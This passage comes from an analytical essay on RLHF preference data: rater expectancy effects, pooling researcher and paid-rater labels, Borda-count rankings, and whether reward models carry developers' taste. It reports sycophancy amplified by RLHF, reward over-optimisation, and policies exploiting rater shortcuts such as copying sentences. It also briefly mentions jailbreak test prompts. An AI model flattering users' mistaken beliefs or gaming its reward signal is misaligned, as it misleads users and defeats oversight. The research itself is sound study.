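Rosenthal and Fode looked for something similar in people by having students ask participants to judge from photographs how successful various strangers were. Students led to expect high ratings collected higher ones. Other psychologists had trouble repeating this, and Theodore Barber and colleagues reported in 1969 that all five of their attempts had failed. Each student also collected ratings under only one expectation, unlike an experimenter comparing a treatment with a control. These criticisms weaken the claim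 that expectations pass easily from one person to another, but they apply less to the results from medicine, where the person with the expectation also gave the score.

Rosnow and Rosenthal also report a weaker influence, from the experimenters' own opinions. In ten experiments, 161 students rated the photographs themselves before collecting ratings from about 900 participants. The correlation between a student's average rating and the average from that student's participants was about 0.15, so the students' opinions accounted for only about 2% of the variation. Nobody in those experiments was trying to pass on an opinion, whereas researchers on an AI project often want raters to learn their standard.

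Raters may also try to work out what the researcher wants. In *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (1962), the psychologist Martin Orne called the cues that let people guess a hypothesis "demand characteristics". He was struck by how cooperative participants were, with some adding up columns of numbers for hours even when he told them to tear up each sheet after finishing it.

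People may respond to cues as slight as the interviewer's sex. Rosnow and Rosenthal describe a 1940 survey about proposed films, including one about Lawrence of Arabia. When interviewers questioned people of their own sex, men were 50% more likely than women to favor that film. When they questioned people of the opposite sex, the difference fell to 14%. Participants seemed to choose films they thought the interviewer would like.

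The effects look small in online surveys, which have no interviewer. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2019), Mummolo and Peterson repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers hoped to find. This didn't change the results, and even paying people to answer as the researchers hoped didn't consistently change them. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth told participants in 11 standard tasks which way the researchers expected them to respond. They compared responses to opposite hints to bound the effect of participants' guesses about what researchers expect, and the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations.

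These are good reasons not to worry much about a stray phrase in the instructions. But survey participants typically answer once, while Stiennon and colleagues' raters worked on the project for a long time, sometimes learned immediately which summary a researcher had chosen, and could lose the job if they performed badly. Mummolo and Peterson found that people weren't very good at adjusting their answers to suit a researcher, but raters could get better at it after being corrected on hundreds of examples.

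Telling raters which answer came from the new model would probably have a larger effect. As a rough parallel, *Blinding in Clinical Trials* reports that letting patients know which treatment they were getting exaggerated the outcomes they reported by 0.56 standard deviations. That figure is probably too high for raters, because some patients may really have felt better from believing in the treatment, while a rater's belief can't improve the answer being rated.

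If a researcher draws her worked examples mostly from cases where her new model did well, raters may learn to associate that model's style with quality, even though the instructions never mention a model. Teaching raters a standard, such as preferring accurate summaries, sets the task and isn't itself an expectancy effect.

Selective checking can do even more damage. Imagine 1,000 comparisons between two equally good models, each of which should win 500. The raters make 100 careless mistakes in each direction, so the recorded result is still 500 to 500. The researcher, surprised that her model didn't win, rechecks only the 500 comparisons it lost. She finds the 100 mistakes among them and asks the raters to correct them. Her model now wins 600 to 400, because the 100 mistakes in its favor remain. A reviewer who examined the corrections wouldn't find the problem, since each correction was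 right.

Something like this apparently happens in ordinary research. Rosnow and Rosenthal report that one of them checked a few readily available experiments for recording mistakes and found that the mistakes favored the researchers' hypotheses more often than chance would predict. The experiments weren't a random sample, and Rosnow and Rosenthal don't generalize from them.

### How easily the judgments move

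An expectation can change a judgment only if the rater might have judged differently without it. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how unstable people's judgments of AI are in two datasets of human feedback, which are closer to preference labeling than studies from medicine or animal behavior. But people in both datasets gave scores rather than choosing between two answers, and a rater whose scores vary may still rank two answers consistently when she sees them together.

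In PRISM, some raters scored an identical exchange more than once. One gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. The second case seems more important for expectancy effects, because the answer can be seen as balanced or as evasive, and a rater who knows which model wrote it has a reason to settle on one reading.

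In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rate how harmful it would be to answer various requests. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent apart from the wording. The same person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. These are large differences for a change of wording, but there were only three pairs, and some raters may have seen a real difference between the two requests.

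Removing inconsistent raters appears to have reversed fewer harm verdicts than the 18.6% the paper reports. The paper's simulation repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took their majority verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, or about 11%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The 18.6% may come from adding the two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or just under 18.7%.

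Ghafouri and colleagues also write that filtering shifts the average harm rating by 13 points. But 13.2 points is the difference between the two halves, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

Even 11% would be a substantial effect, but it isn't clear that inconsistency caused it. The paper doesn't report how many verdicts would change if a random half of the raters were dropped. Its measure of inconsistency is also debatable, because it depends on how much a person's scores vary among prompts on the same theme. A careful rater might give a low score to a question about how to avoid self-injury and a high score to a request for methods. She would then look less consistent than someone who gave both a high score, so the filter may remove some of the more discerning raters. That could partly explain why the remaining raters considered the prompts more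 harmful on average.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that working conditions such as stress or distressing material could also change what raters prefer for as long as those conditions last. They propose a plan for testing this but have not measured such an effect.

Averaging over more raters doesn't remove a bias caused by fatigue, just as it doesn't remove one caused by a researcher's hopes. Suppose raters choose the warmer of two answers 50% of the time when rested and 60% of the time when exhausted. If half the labels come from exhausted raters, the warmer answer wins 55% of the time. Hiring more people to work under the same conditions won't change that, even if they tire independently of one another.

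If raters tire together, their labels are less informative than their number suggests. A set of n labels with an average correlation of ρ between them gives the same precision as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent labels. With a correlation of 0.01, 1,000 labels are equivalent to about 91 independent ones. The same would happen if a team absorbed one researcher's expectations from the same set of examples.

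Most public evidence about strain among these workers comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is less about people who rank answers. Researchers could start by comparing the same rater's choices early and late in a shift. Timestamps are often available for this, but it also requires rater IDs, which are often missing.

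## What a reward model learns from two groups of raters

Researchers and paid raters may label the same pair differently because they differ in taste, care or expectations. Engineers usually pool the labels, training a single reward model on all of them without regard to who gave them. In simple cases, arithmetic is enough to predict what the model will learn.

### A weighted vote

Suppose a dataset contains many comparisons between a concise answer and a full one. Researchers pick the concise answer 90% of the time, and paid raters pick it 40% of the time. If researchers supply a share s of the labels, the fraction of all labels that favor the concise answer is

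p = s × 0.90 + (1 − s) × 0.40

If the model predicts that the concise answer wins with probability q, the labels' opposing pushes on the score gap cancel when p(1 − q) = (1 − p)q, which happens only when q equals p. The model therefore predicts the pooled percentage, and the score gap is its log-odds:

gap = log[p / (1 − p)]

| Researchers' share of labels | Pooled preference for the concise answer | Score gap |
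|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | −0.41 |
| 10% | 45% | −0.20 |
| 20% | 50% | 0 |
| 30% | 55% | +0.20 |
| 100% | 90% | +2.20 |

The model's preference flips when researchers supply 20% of the labels. Researchers are 40 points above an even split and raters are 10 points below it, so one researcher label offsets four rater labels.

Whether the reward model scores full or concise answers higher depends on the labeling budget. If a team pays for 9,000 labels and adds 1,000 of its own, the model scores full answers higher. If the money runs out after 2,000 paid labels, the same 1,000 researcher labels make up a third of the dataset, and the model scores concise answers higher.

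The pooled percentage may not describe anyone's preferences. When researchers supply 30% of the labels, the model predicts that the concise answer wins 55% of the time, which is far below the researchers' 90% and well above the paid raters' 40%. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on correcting reward models for differences between raters, makes the same point that pooled scores fit an average rater who doesn't correspond to any individual.

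### Consistent groups count for more

A group that nearly always gives the same answer has more influence per label than a group whose answers are more evenly split. Suppose both groups follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the concise answer scores two points higher than the alternative for researchers and half a point lower for raters. Researchers then pick it 88% of the time and raters 38%. The combined labels split evenly when researchers supply just over 24% of them, so the concise answer can win a majority even when raters supply three quarters of the labels.

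That might seem fair if researchers care more about the answer, but they may just have had more time. In the original example, suppose raters pick the concise answer 40% of the time because they are rushed and guess on half the pairs, and would pick it 30% of the time if they had enough time. If researchers supply 30% of the labels, the pooled preference for the concise answer is 55% with rushed raters and 48% with careful ones. Giving raters more time would reverse the model's preference without changing anyone's taste.

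Researchers can also become more consistent by settling their disagreements before they label. If they went from picking the concise answer 90% of the time to picking it every time, the share of labels they need to balance the raters would fall from 20% to about 17%, the lowest that greater consistency can make it.

Because of this ceiling, pooling underweights very strong preferences. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example where 90% of people score one answer half a point higher than another, while the other 10% find it offensive and score it 10.5 points lower. The offensive answer's average score is 0.6 points lower, but about 56% of the pooled labels would favor it. The same would happen if the 10% were researchers who had noticed a dangerous error in the answer.

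### Which prompts researchers label

A reward model can learn different preferences for different subjects, so the researchers' influence on it depends on their share of the labels on each kind of prompt. Their share of the whole dataset can be a misleading measure of that influence.

Suppose 1,000 of a dataset's 10,000 comparisons involve sensitive prompts, and researchers again supply 1,000 labels. For simplicity, assume each group's taste is the same on every prompt. The table shows how often the labels favor the concise answer, with the score gap in brackets.

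| Where researchers label | Sensitive prompts | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 45% (−0.20) | 45% (−0.20) |
| Half on sensitive prompts | 65% (+0.62) | 43% (−0.29) |
| Only on sensitive prompts | 90% (+2.20) | 40% (−0.41) |

In every row, researchers supply 10% of the labels and 45% of all labels favor the concise answer. But in the last row, the researchers' labels alone determine how the model judges sensitive prompts. A team could easily create this situation unintentionally, because it may trust paid raters least on those prompts.

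*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) reports this effect in Anthropic's data. In one part of the dataset, raters picked the more helpful answer, and in the other they picked the less harmful one. The reward model wasn't told which rule a rater was following, but it could infer this from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke bad behavior. Models trained on both parts scored answers by harmlessness when the prompt was harmful and by helpfulness when it wasn't. The labels differed here because the raters had different instructions, but labels from two groups with different tastes would have the same effect.

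To study what happens when the prompt doesn't reveal which rule a label follows, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite rule. They tested reward models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful one. A model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of pairs, one trained only on harmlessness labels did so in 3.7%, and one trained on both did so in 25.1%. A reward model trained on two kinds of label can therefore learn two separate rules or a compromise, depending on which prompts each kind covers.

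### Different people or different items?

If researchers label all the sensitive prompts and nothing else, the dataset shows a 90% preference for concise answers on sensitive prompts and 40% elsewhere. The researchers' taste and the sensitivity of the prompts would explain the difference equally well.

To tell whether the difference in labels comes from the prompts or the people, the team needs an overlap set, in which both groups label the same comparisons. A provenance field, which records whether a researcher or a paid rater gave each label, can't settle this alone because the two groups labeled different subjects. If raters pick the concise answer on about 90% of a sample of sensitive prompts, the difference comes from the prompts, whereas a rate of about 40% means it comes from the people. Fifty comparisons would be enough to tell, since the standard error would be at most about 7 points.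 The team still needs the provenance field, because the overlap set is of little use without a record of which group gave each label.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous choices between two answers reveal the average preference but nothing about the source of disagreement, however many labels are collected. If the labels on a pair split evenly, everyone might be guessing, half the people might firmly prefer each answer, or everyone might consider the answers equally good and pick one only because the form requires it. A developer should respond differently to these cases, but anonymous labels would look the same in all three.

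Asking the same person the same question twice helps separate guessing from firm disagreement. If everyone is guessing, people contradict themselves as often as they contradict one another, but if they have lasting differences, they contradict themselves less often. Saravanan and colleagues show that, when the labels are coded as +1 and −1, the difference between the two rates is half the variance in people's lasting preferences.

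With a researchers' share of 20%, any two labels in the running example disagree 50% of the time. Researchers would contradict themselves 18% of the time and raters 48%, for a weighted average of 42%. The 8-point gap between disagreement and self-contradiction shows that some people have lasting differences, but only a provenance field would show whether those differences are between researchers and raters. If 40% of the raters always picked the concise answer and the rest never did, average self-contradiction would fall below 4%, and most of the lasting disagreement would be among the raters themselves.

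The repeat method also assumes that people don't just remember their first answer. Saravanan and colleagues tested it only on data they generated from their own model.

Rankings of three or more answers contain more information than pairs. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of the theory, reports that such rankings are needed to recover the different types of rater behind a dataset. A dataset that stores each ranking as separate anonymous pairs loses the extra information.

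Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a partial warning sign for datasets that don't record where each label came from. Their reward model gives each answer a range of scores, and they calculate how much of the variation in scores the answers themselves explain. In one version of the model, the answers explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the mixture. A low figure shows that something besides the text influences the labels, but that could be ordinary carelessness, so it isn't evidence of two groups.

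### Two Bradley-Terry groups don't make one

Pooled labels generally don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, even if each group's labels follow it perfectly. Suppose half the labels come from researchers who give a concise answer 4 points, a medium one 2 and a full one 0, and the other half come from raters who like all three equally.

| Pair | Researchers | Raters | Pooled | Pooled log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
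| Concise over medium | 88% | 50% | 69% | 0.80 |
| Medium over full | 88% | 50% | 69% | 0.80 |
| Concise over full | 98% | 50% | 74% | 1.05 |

In a Bradley-Terry model, score gaps add up. If concise is 0.80 ahead of medium and medium is 0.80 ahead of full, concise should be 1.60 ahead of full. In the labels it is only 1.05 ahead, so no set of three scores fits all three rows. The gap is smaller because researchers already choose the concise answer over the medium one 88% of the time, which can't rise much against the full one, and raters choose the concise answer at the same rate in both comparisons.

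Training then finds a compromise. If the dataset contains equal numbers of the three pairs, the best fit puts the scores of neighboring answers 0.63 apart. The model then predicts 65% for the neighboring pairs, where the true rate is 69%, and 78% for concise over full, where it is 74%. If the dataset contains only neighboring pairs, the model fits them exactly but predicts 83% for concise over full, a pair nobody compared. More labels on the same pairs wouldn't correct these errors.

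These errors are fairly small, and the model still ranks the answers correctly. In other cases, the choice of pairs can change the ranking.

### Why pooling amounts to a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater was. They prove that a reward model trained on pooled labels ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats another answer from the set.

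As before, the pushes on each score cancel at the best fit, so an answer's predicted wins, summed over all its opponents, equal its actual wins. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every opponent, so its total is higher too. Ranking the answers by score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by total wins.

The theorem assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally common, a reward model that can give each answer any score, and training that reaches the best fit. A small penalty on large scores guarantees that a best fit exists and doesn't change the result. Real reward models are trained on only a few answers to each prompt and have to generalize from them, so their rankings may differ from the Borda count.

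If researchers supply 25% of the labels in the running example, the concise answer narrowly beats the full one. The example can also include a chatty answer, which researchers dislike and raters rank between the other two.

| Pair | Researchers | Raters | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise over full | 90% | 40% | 52.5% |
| Concise over chatty | 99% | 45% | 58.5% |
| Full over chatty | 95% | 55% | 65.0% |

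The full answer now has the higher score, winning 56.3% of the time on average against 55.5% for the concise answer, although most labels still favor the concise answer when the two are compared directly. Researchers reject the chatty answer almost every time, whichever answer it is paired with, so their labels on those pairs give the concise answer almost no advantage over the full one. The raters' labels on the same pairs favor the full answer by 10 points.

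Whoever decides which outputs to compare can therefore change the ranking without labeling anything. Shirali and colleagues extended the Borda result to direct preference optimization and to datasets where some answers appear more often than others. Using scores they estimated for different groups of respondents to 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, they found that changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136. The questions were about people's opinions and plans, such as whether they would buy an electric car, so the numbers don't show how often this happens with AI answers.

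Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that Borda counts also give raters an incentive to vote strategically by misreporting their preferences. If the researchers in the last example claimed to prefer the chatty answer to the full one every time, the full answer's average would fall to about 44% and the concise answer would rank first. Researchers probably don't do this on purpose, but they understand the training method better than other raters do.

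Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy for people with different preferences should maximize their average score. The Borda count gives the same ranking as the average score if people's departures from the average are equally random for every answer. A shared taste for concise answers breaks this condition because it raises some answers' scores and lowers others'.

No other training method can recover the average from anonymous comparisons in every case. Suppose half the people prefer the full answer by three points and the other half prefer the concise one by one point. The average favors the full answer by one point. If the strengths are swapped, it favors the concise answer by one point. When everyone picks the answer they score higher, the labels split evenly in both cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that the problem remains when people's choices are partly random, as in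 the Bradley-Terry model.

### Simulations with three groups

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters: 20 who preferred concise answers, 20 who preferred detailed ones and 20 who preferred technical ones. The raters made 971 comparisons across 20 prompts. The researchers trained one reward model on all the labels and separate models on three clusters of raters who made similar choices. The single model predicted 46.9% of the choices correctly, and the separate models predicted 67.9%.

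The pooled model did no better than chance, as one would expect if three conflicting preferences roughly cancel out. But the experiment is weak evidence about how much pooling harms a real reward model. The reward model was a simple logistic regression with 768 inputs, trained on only about 730 comparisons. The test set, drawn from a quarter of the raters, had roughly 240 comparisons, or about 80 per group. Raters were clustered by the answers they had preferred, and the paper doesn't explain whether the test choices were kept out of that step. If they weren't, the separate models had an unfair advantage.

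Gopinadh and colleagues conclude from a simulation that majority groups dominate training. They call one group the majority and the other two minorities, but each group had 20 raters, so the simulation can't show what happens when one group is larger. They also trained only a reward model, not a policy.

In a larger test, Shirali and colleagues found a much smaller effect. They relabeled Anthropic's comparisons to imitate users who like long, short or medium-length text, and trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to predict the labels. The reward model trained on the pooled labels ranked 89.6% of test pairs the same way as the users' average score. A model trained only on pairs that all three types of user labeled the same way reached 93.9%. But the two studies measured different things, and a single set of scores can come close to the average of three conflicting groups while predicting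 each group's own choices badly.

### How the policy exaggerates a small gap

The final stage of RLHF can turn a slight preference in the reward model into a very strong one in the policy. If training maximizes the reward minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best possible policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where π₀ is the starting model and β sets the size of the penalty. The odds of a concise answer over a full one are therefore multiplied by exp(gap/β). Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05 for their main summarization models. Applied to the running example, with a starting model that gives both answers equally often, that value produces the following:

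| Researchers' share of labels | Score gap | Odds multiplied by | Concise answers from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.20 | 0.018 | 2% |
| 20% | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 22% | +0.04 | 2.2 | 69% |
| 30% | +0.20 | 55 | 98% |

With a β of 1, the policy would give concise answers 45% of the time when researchers supply 10% of the labels, and 55% of the time when they supply 30%, the same rates as in the labels. With a small β, the policy would almost always give the kind of answer that scores higher, even if the difference in score is small.

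Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested this kind of amplification on another bias, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they collected 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreement scored higher, and less often on the others.

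This supports the predicted direction of the effect, but not its size. Picking the best of several answers depends only on how the scores rank them, so it doesn't follow the formula above. Shapira and colleagues also found that a model agreed with mistakes more often after reinforcement learning than before.

Real training is unlikely to turn a gap of 0.20 into a 98% preference. The formula describes a policy that can change the probability of each answer independently and trains until it can't improve, but an actual policy has limited capacity and stops after a fixed amount of computation. The result also depends on the starting model. If that model gave concise answers only 0.1% of the time, multiplying the odds by 55 would raise that to about 5%.

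Length is only one of the things that affect the score. If a full answer is correct and a concise one is wrong, the reward model may score them two points apart, which is much more than a gap of 0.20. When β is small, rare answers with extremely high scores can largely determine the result, so the policy may move toward full answers even if concise ones score higher on average.

The reward model's estimate of the gap is also uncertain. With 400 labels on pairs that differ mainly in length, the standard error of the gap is about 0.10. With 100 labels it is 0.20, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance, and the policy would still amplify it.

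Developers also have a reason to stop training a policy well before it maximizes the reward model's score. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early reward model, using different penalties to vary how heavily they optimized. Light optimization produced summaries that raters liked better, but heavier optimization made the summaries worse, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

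## Whether trained reward models carry their developers' taste

A policy may give short answers nearly every time because its developers prefer them, but the cause could also be hurried raters, a line in the instructions, or the language model the developers started with. The policy's answers alone can't show which it is.

### A claim that can be tested

Showing that a reward model carries developer taste because of the developers' labels takes evidence for four statements:

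- The model gives some kind of answer higher scores than the alternatives.
- The developers prefer that kind of answer.
- The target population doesn't, or prefers it much less.
- The model would score it lower if training had left out the developers' labels.

Several recent studies measure what reward models favor, and some measure what wider populations prefer, but researchers rarely ask the developers the same questions.

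The size of the effect can also help show whether pooling the labels explains it. Suppose users pick the concise answer 45% of the time, developers pick it 80% of the time, and the reward model predicts 70%. The model's prediction is 25 points above the users' rate, out of a 35-point gap between users and developers. If developers supplied 10% of the labels and the paid raters judged as users do, pooling would account for only 3.5 of those 25 points, and something else would have to explain the other 21.5.

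There are at least six, and each suggests its own experiment:

| Possible cause | What to change while keeping everything else fixed |
|---|---|
| Developers' labels | Replace them with paid raters' labels on the same comparisons |
| Raters' shortcuts | Give the same raters more time |
| Written instructions | Give the same raters different instructions |
| Rater selection | Have rejected applicants label the same comparisons |
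| Leanings of the pretrained model | Train a different base model on the same labels |
| AI feedback | Rewrite the principles, or replace the AI's labels with people's |
| Choice of answers to compare | Show raters a more varied set |

If developers' taste got in through the instructions, the screening test or the principles, deleting researcher labels from the dataset would change nothing.

### Training with and without researcher labels

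The most direct test would be to compare a reward model trained with the researchers' labels to one trained without them. Published experiments that do this are hard to find, but two recent studies come fairly close.

Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, trained separate reward models for individual people. Two PhD researchers each rated the same 2,000 AI-written research ideas, five for each of 400 requests. Each model was trained on one researcher's ratings for 320 of the requests, then tested on the other 80 by predicting which of two ideas a researcher had rated higher. When predicting the first researcher's choices, the first researcher's model was right on 76.6% of pairs and the second researcher's model on 74.7%. When predicting the second researcher's choices, the second researcher's model was right on 80.0% of pairs and the first researcher's model on 74.6%.

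A reward model can evidently learn something about one person's taste from a couple of thousand ratings, though most of what these two models learned applied to both people. With at most 800 test pairs, the first researcher's two-point margin could easily be due to chance.

Gu and colleagues then trained a policy on each reward model. One researcher preferred their own policy's ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the other did in 17 of 30. Random choices would produce at least 19 out of 30 one time in ten, so this is weak evidence that either policy had acquired its researcher's taste. The study also never mixed different people's ratings, so it can't show how much influence a minority of researcher labels would have in a mixed dataset.

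In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) changed some of the labels in a dataset from LMArena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. Users there often voted against refusals and in favor of unsafe answers. The researchers reversed the votes in up to 1,000 comparisons where this pattern was strongest, then trained the same kind of reward model again. On the safety part of a standard test, where guessing gets 25%, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Accuracy on the rest of the test hardly changed.

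The change replaced users' choices with the ones the researchers wanted and left the rest of the training the same. An automatic method chose the pairs and nobody judged them one by one, so the new labels weren't researcher labels in the usual sense. If LMArena's users are the target population, the retrained model carries its developers' taste, though many people would still consider it the better model.

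Reversing the votes also changed which language models appeared to be best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points in LMArena's chess-style Elo ranking and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A gain of that size raises a model's expected win rate against a previously equal rival from 50% to about 66%.

A proper experiment on researcher labels would need three versions of one dataset. In the first, paid raters would supply all the labels. In the second, researchers would relabel a random 10% of the comparisons. In the third, other paid raters would relabel the same 10%, to show how much relabeling alone changes the reward model. Researchers and a sample of the target population would then judge a separate set of test pairs.

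Each version would also need several training runs. In the example above, mixing in 10% researcher labels should move the model by 3.5 points. If otherwise identical runs typically differ from their average by 2 points, comparing one run of each version wouldn't reliably detect that effect, but comparing ten of each would.

### A model that followed its raters instead

The summarization models that Ziegler and colleagues trained in 2019 departed from their developers' taste. Although the researchers had taught the task to the labeling firm with about 100 comparisons of their own, the models trained on 60,000 labels from paid raters copied whole sentences, which the researchers hadn't wanted. They did so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Raters preferred the results to human-written summaries for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles.

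The instructions told raters to penalize inaccuracy and repetition but didn't mention copying, and copying a sentence is an easy way to avoid mistakes. Ziegler and colleagues didn't think this fully explained the result, because raters also strongly preferred the copied summaries to the human-written ones. They concluded that the raters' judgments didn't match the researchers' idea of quality, and suspected that some raters mainly checked for copying because it was quick.

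The raters may have had better reasons than that, since many of the human-written summaries that raters marked down in OpenAI's next project had real faults. Either way, the 2019 models followed the paid raters' judgments where those differed from the researchers'.

The 96% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the test used raters from the same company and the same instructions as training. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous". It can show that a model satisfies its raters, but a model that exploits their shortcuts will also do well.

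OpenAI's InstructGPT project partly avoided this problem by testing reward models on raters who had supplied none of the training labels. The models predicted these raters' preferences nearly as well, so they hadn't just memorized a few people's quirks. But these raters had passed the same screening test and read the same instructions as the raters who supplied the training labels. If the screening or the instructions had introduced the researchers' taste, both groups would share it, and the models would still pass. A test for developer taste needs raters whom the researchers have neither trained nor selected for their opinions.

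### What preference datasets favor

Movva and colleagues searched seven datasets for preferences without specifying them in advance. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and took the difference between the two lists in each pair of answers. A small neural network then learned to describe each difference using about four of 32 features. A language model named each feature based on examples, and the researchers used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

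| Feature of the answer | Dataset | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the request | LMArena | −31 |
| Goes along with a violent or illegal request | Anthropic, 2022 | −14 |
| Expresses uncertainty or deflects | Anthropic, 2022 | −14 |
| Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | PRISM | −14 |
| Gives a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | PRISM | −8 |
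| Uses informal language or slang | Reddit | +7 |
| Emphasizes sustainability | Community Alignment | −34 |

On average, the features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing, so they miss much of what such a model learns. The regression also can't show whose taste a feature reflects, because it uses only the texts and the choices.

Refusals are probably the best candidate for developer taste in the table. AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, and LMArena's users vote heavily against refusals. But Anthropic's crowdworkers tended to reject answers that went along with violent or illegal requests. For part of Anthropic's dataset, their task was to pick the more harmful answer, which Anthropic then treated as the rejected one. A developer's views on refusing can therefore enter a dataset through its instructions to the paid raters who label the data.

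In the same data, the penalty for expressing uncertainty looks more like Ziegler's copying result. Anthropic had told its crowdworkers that inventing a flight price was terrible, yet the crowdworkers' choices could teach a reward model to penalize admitting ignorance. Movva and colleagues warn that a model could learn to avoid expressing uncertainty altogether, instead of learning only to give a helpful answer where it can.

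The examples suggest that raters in Community Alignment gave sustainability a 34-point penalty because it had little to do with what the user had asked. The penalty could easily be misread as indifference to the environment, but 75% of the raters described themselves as politically center or left. A reward model could still learn from these labels to penalize sustainability even where it is relevant.

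### The model underneath

A reward model starts out as a language model, and some of its preferences may come from pretraining rather than from its preference labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had the reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer. Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while those built on Gemma favored words about love and relationships. One developer had trained a reward model on each base with the same preference data. The Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest, and the Llama version scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

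To check that the base model was the cause, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The difference between the two was largest at the start of training. With 77,000 comparisons, it narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed constant. About 100,000 comparisons removed most of it, but both models still differed from one trained from a third base model, Qwen.

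OpenAI's 2020 summarization dataset has about 65,000 comparisons. A team that trains a reward model on a dataset of that size and finds an unexpected preference should check whether the preference came from the base model before attributing it to the researchers' or raters' labels.

The reward models started from versions of Llama and Gemma that Meta and Google had already trained to follow instructions, so the companies' own preference data could have caused the difference. But the versions that had only been pretrained differed in the same way. The study covers only very short answers and a few kinds of value, and the results may differ for, say, a preference for caution in medical advice.

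The starting model can also affect behavior. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarization models on raters' choices. Models that had first learned from human-written summaries copied whole sentences 6% of the time on Reddit posts and 30% on news articles, compared with 71% and 98% for models that had not.

Their Reddit model tended to skip greetings, a habit that could appear to come from the raters' labels but was already present in the original model. The Reddit model began 28% of its summaries by copying the first three words of the post, but it almost never did so when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hello".

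### Reward models and survey respondents

If reward models reproduced their developers' opinions, they should agree most with people like AI developers. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with Americans' answers to 493 opinion questions from Pew Research surveys. Each model scored every answer choice, and Elle converted the scores into percentages to compare them with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

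The reward models came closest to people from the American South with less formal education. Although the models came from several teams, they ranked the groups similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. These results are some evidence against the simplest version of the theory that reward models carry their developers' taste, since AI researchers usually have a lot of formal education.

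But the developers didn't take the survey, and the method might produce this ranking even if the models favored no answers. A model that scores all the choices about equally ends up with nearly equal percentages, which best match groups whose members are divided. Groups with firm shared views would match worst, and people with more extreme political views did rank relatively low. Doubling all of a model's scores would also change its percentages without changing the order in which it ranks the answers.

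Overall agreement with people varied mostly by model. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the match with all PRISM participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. Beaver scored lowest. It came from the Peking University project whose raters had to match the researchers' answer keys at least 90% of the time. Strict screening would produce a low match if it had replaced ordinary people's taste with the researchers'. However, the seven models also differ in base model, data and score scale, so Elle's comparison can't isolate the effect of screening.

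### Who chooses and what they can choose from

PRISM gives better evidence on the choice of raters because researchers can use its data to change who decides while keeping all the ratings fixed. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people born in 75 countries talk to 21 language models in late 2023 and score the answers. To simulate a small group picking one model for everyone, they repeatedly drew people from the US sample, took the model each group rated highest on average, and calculated how well it suited others.

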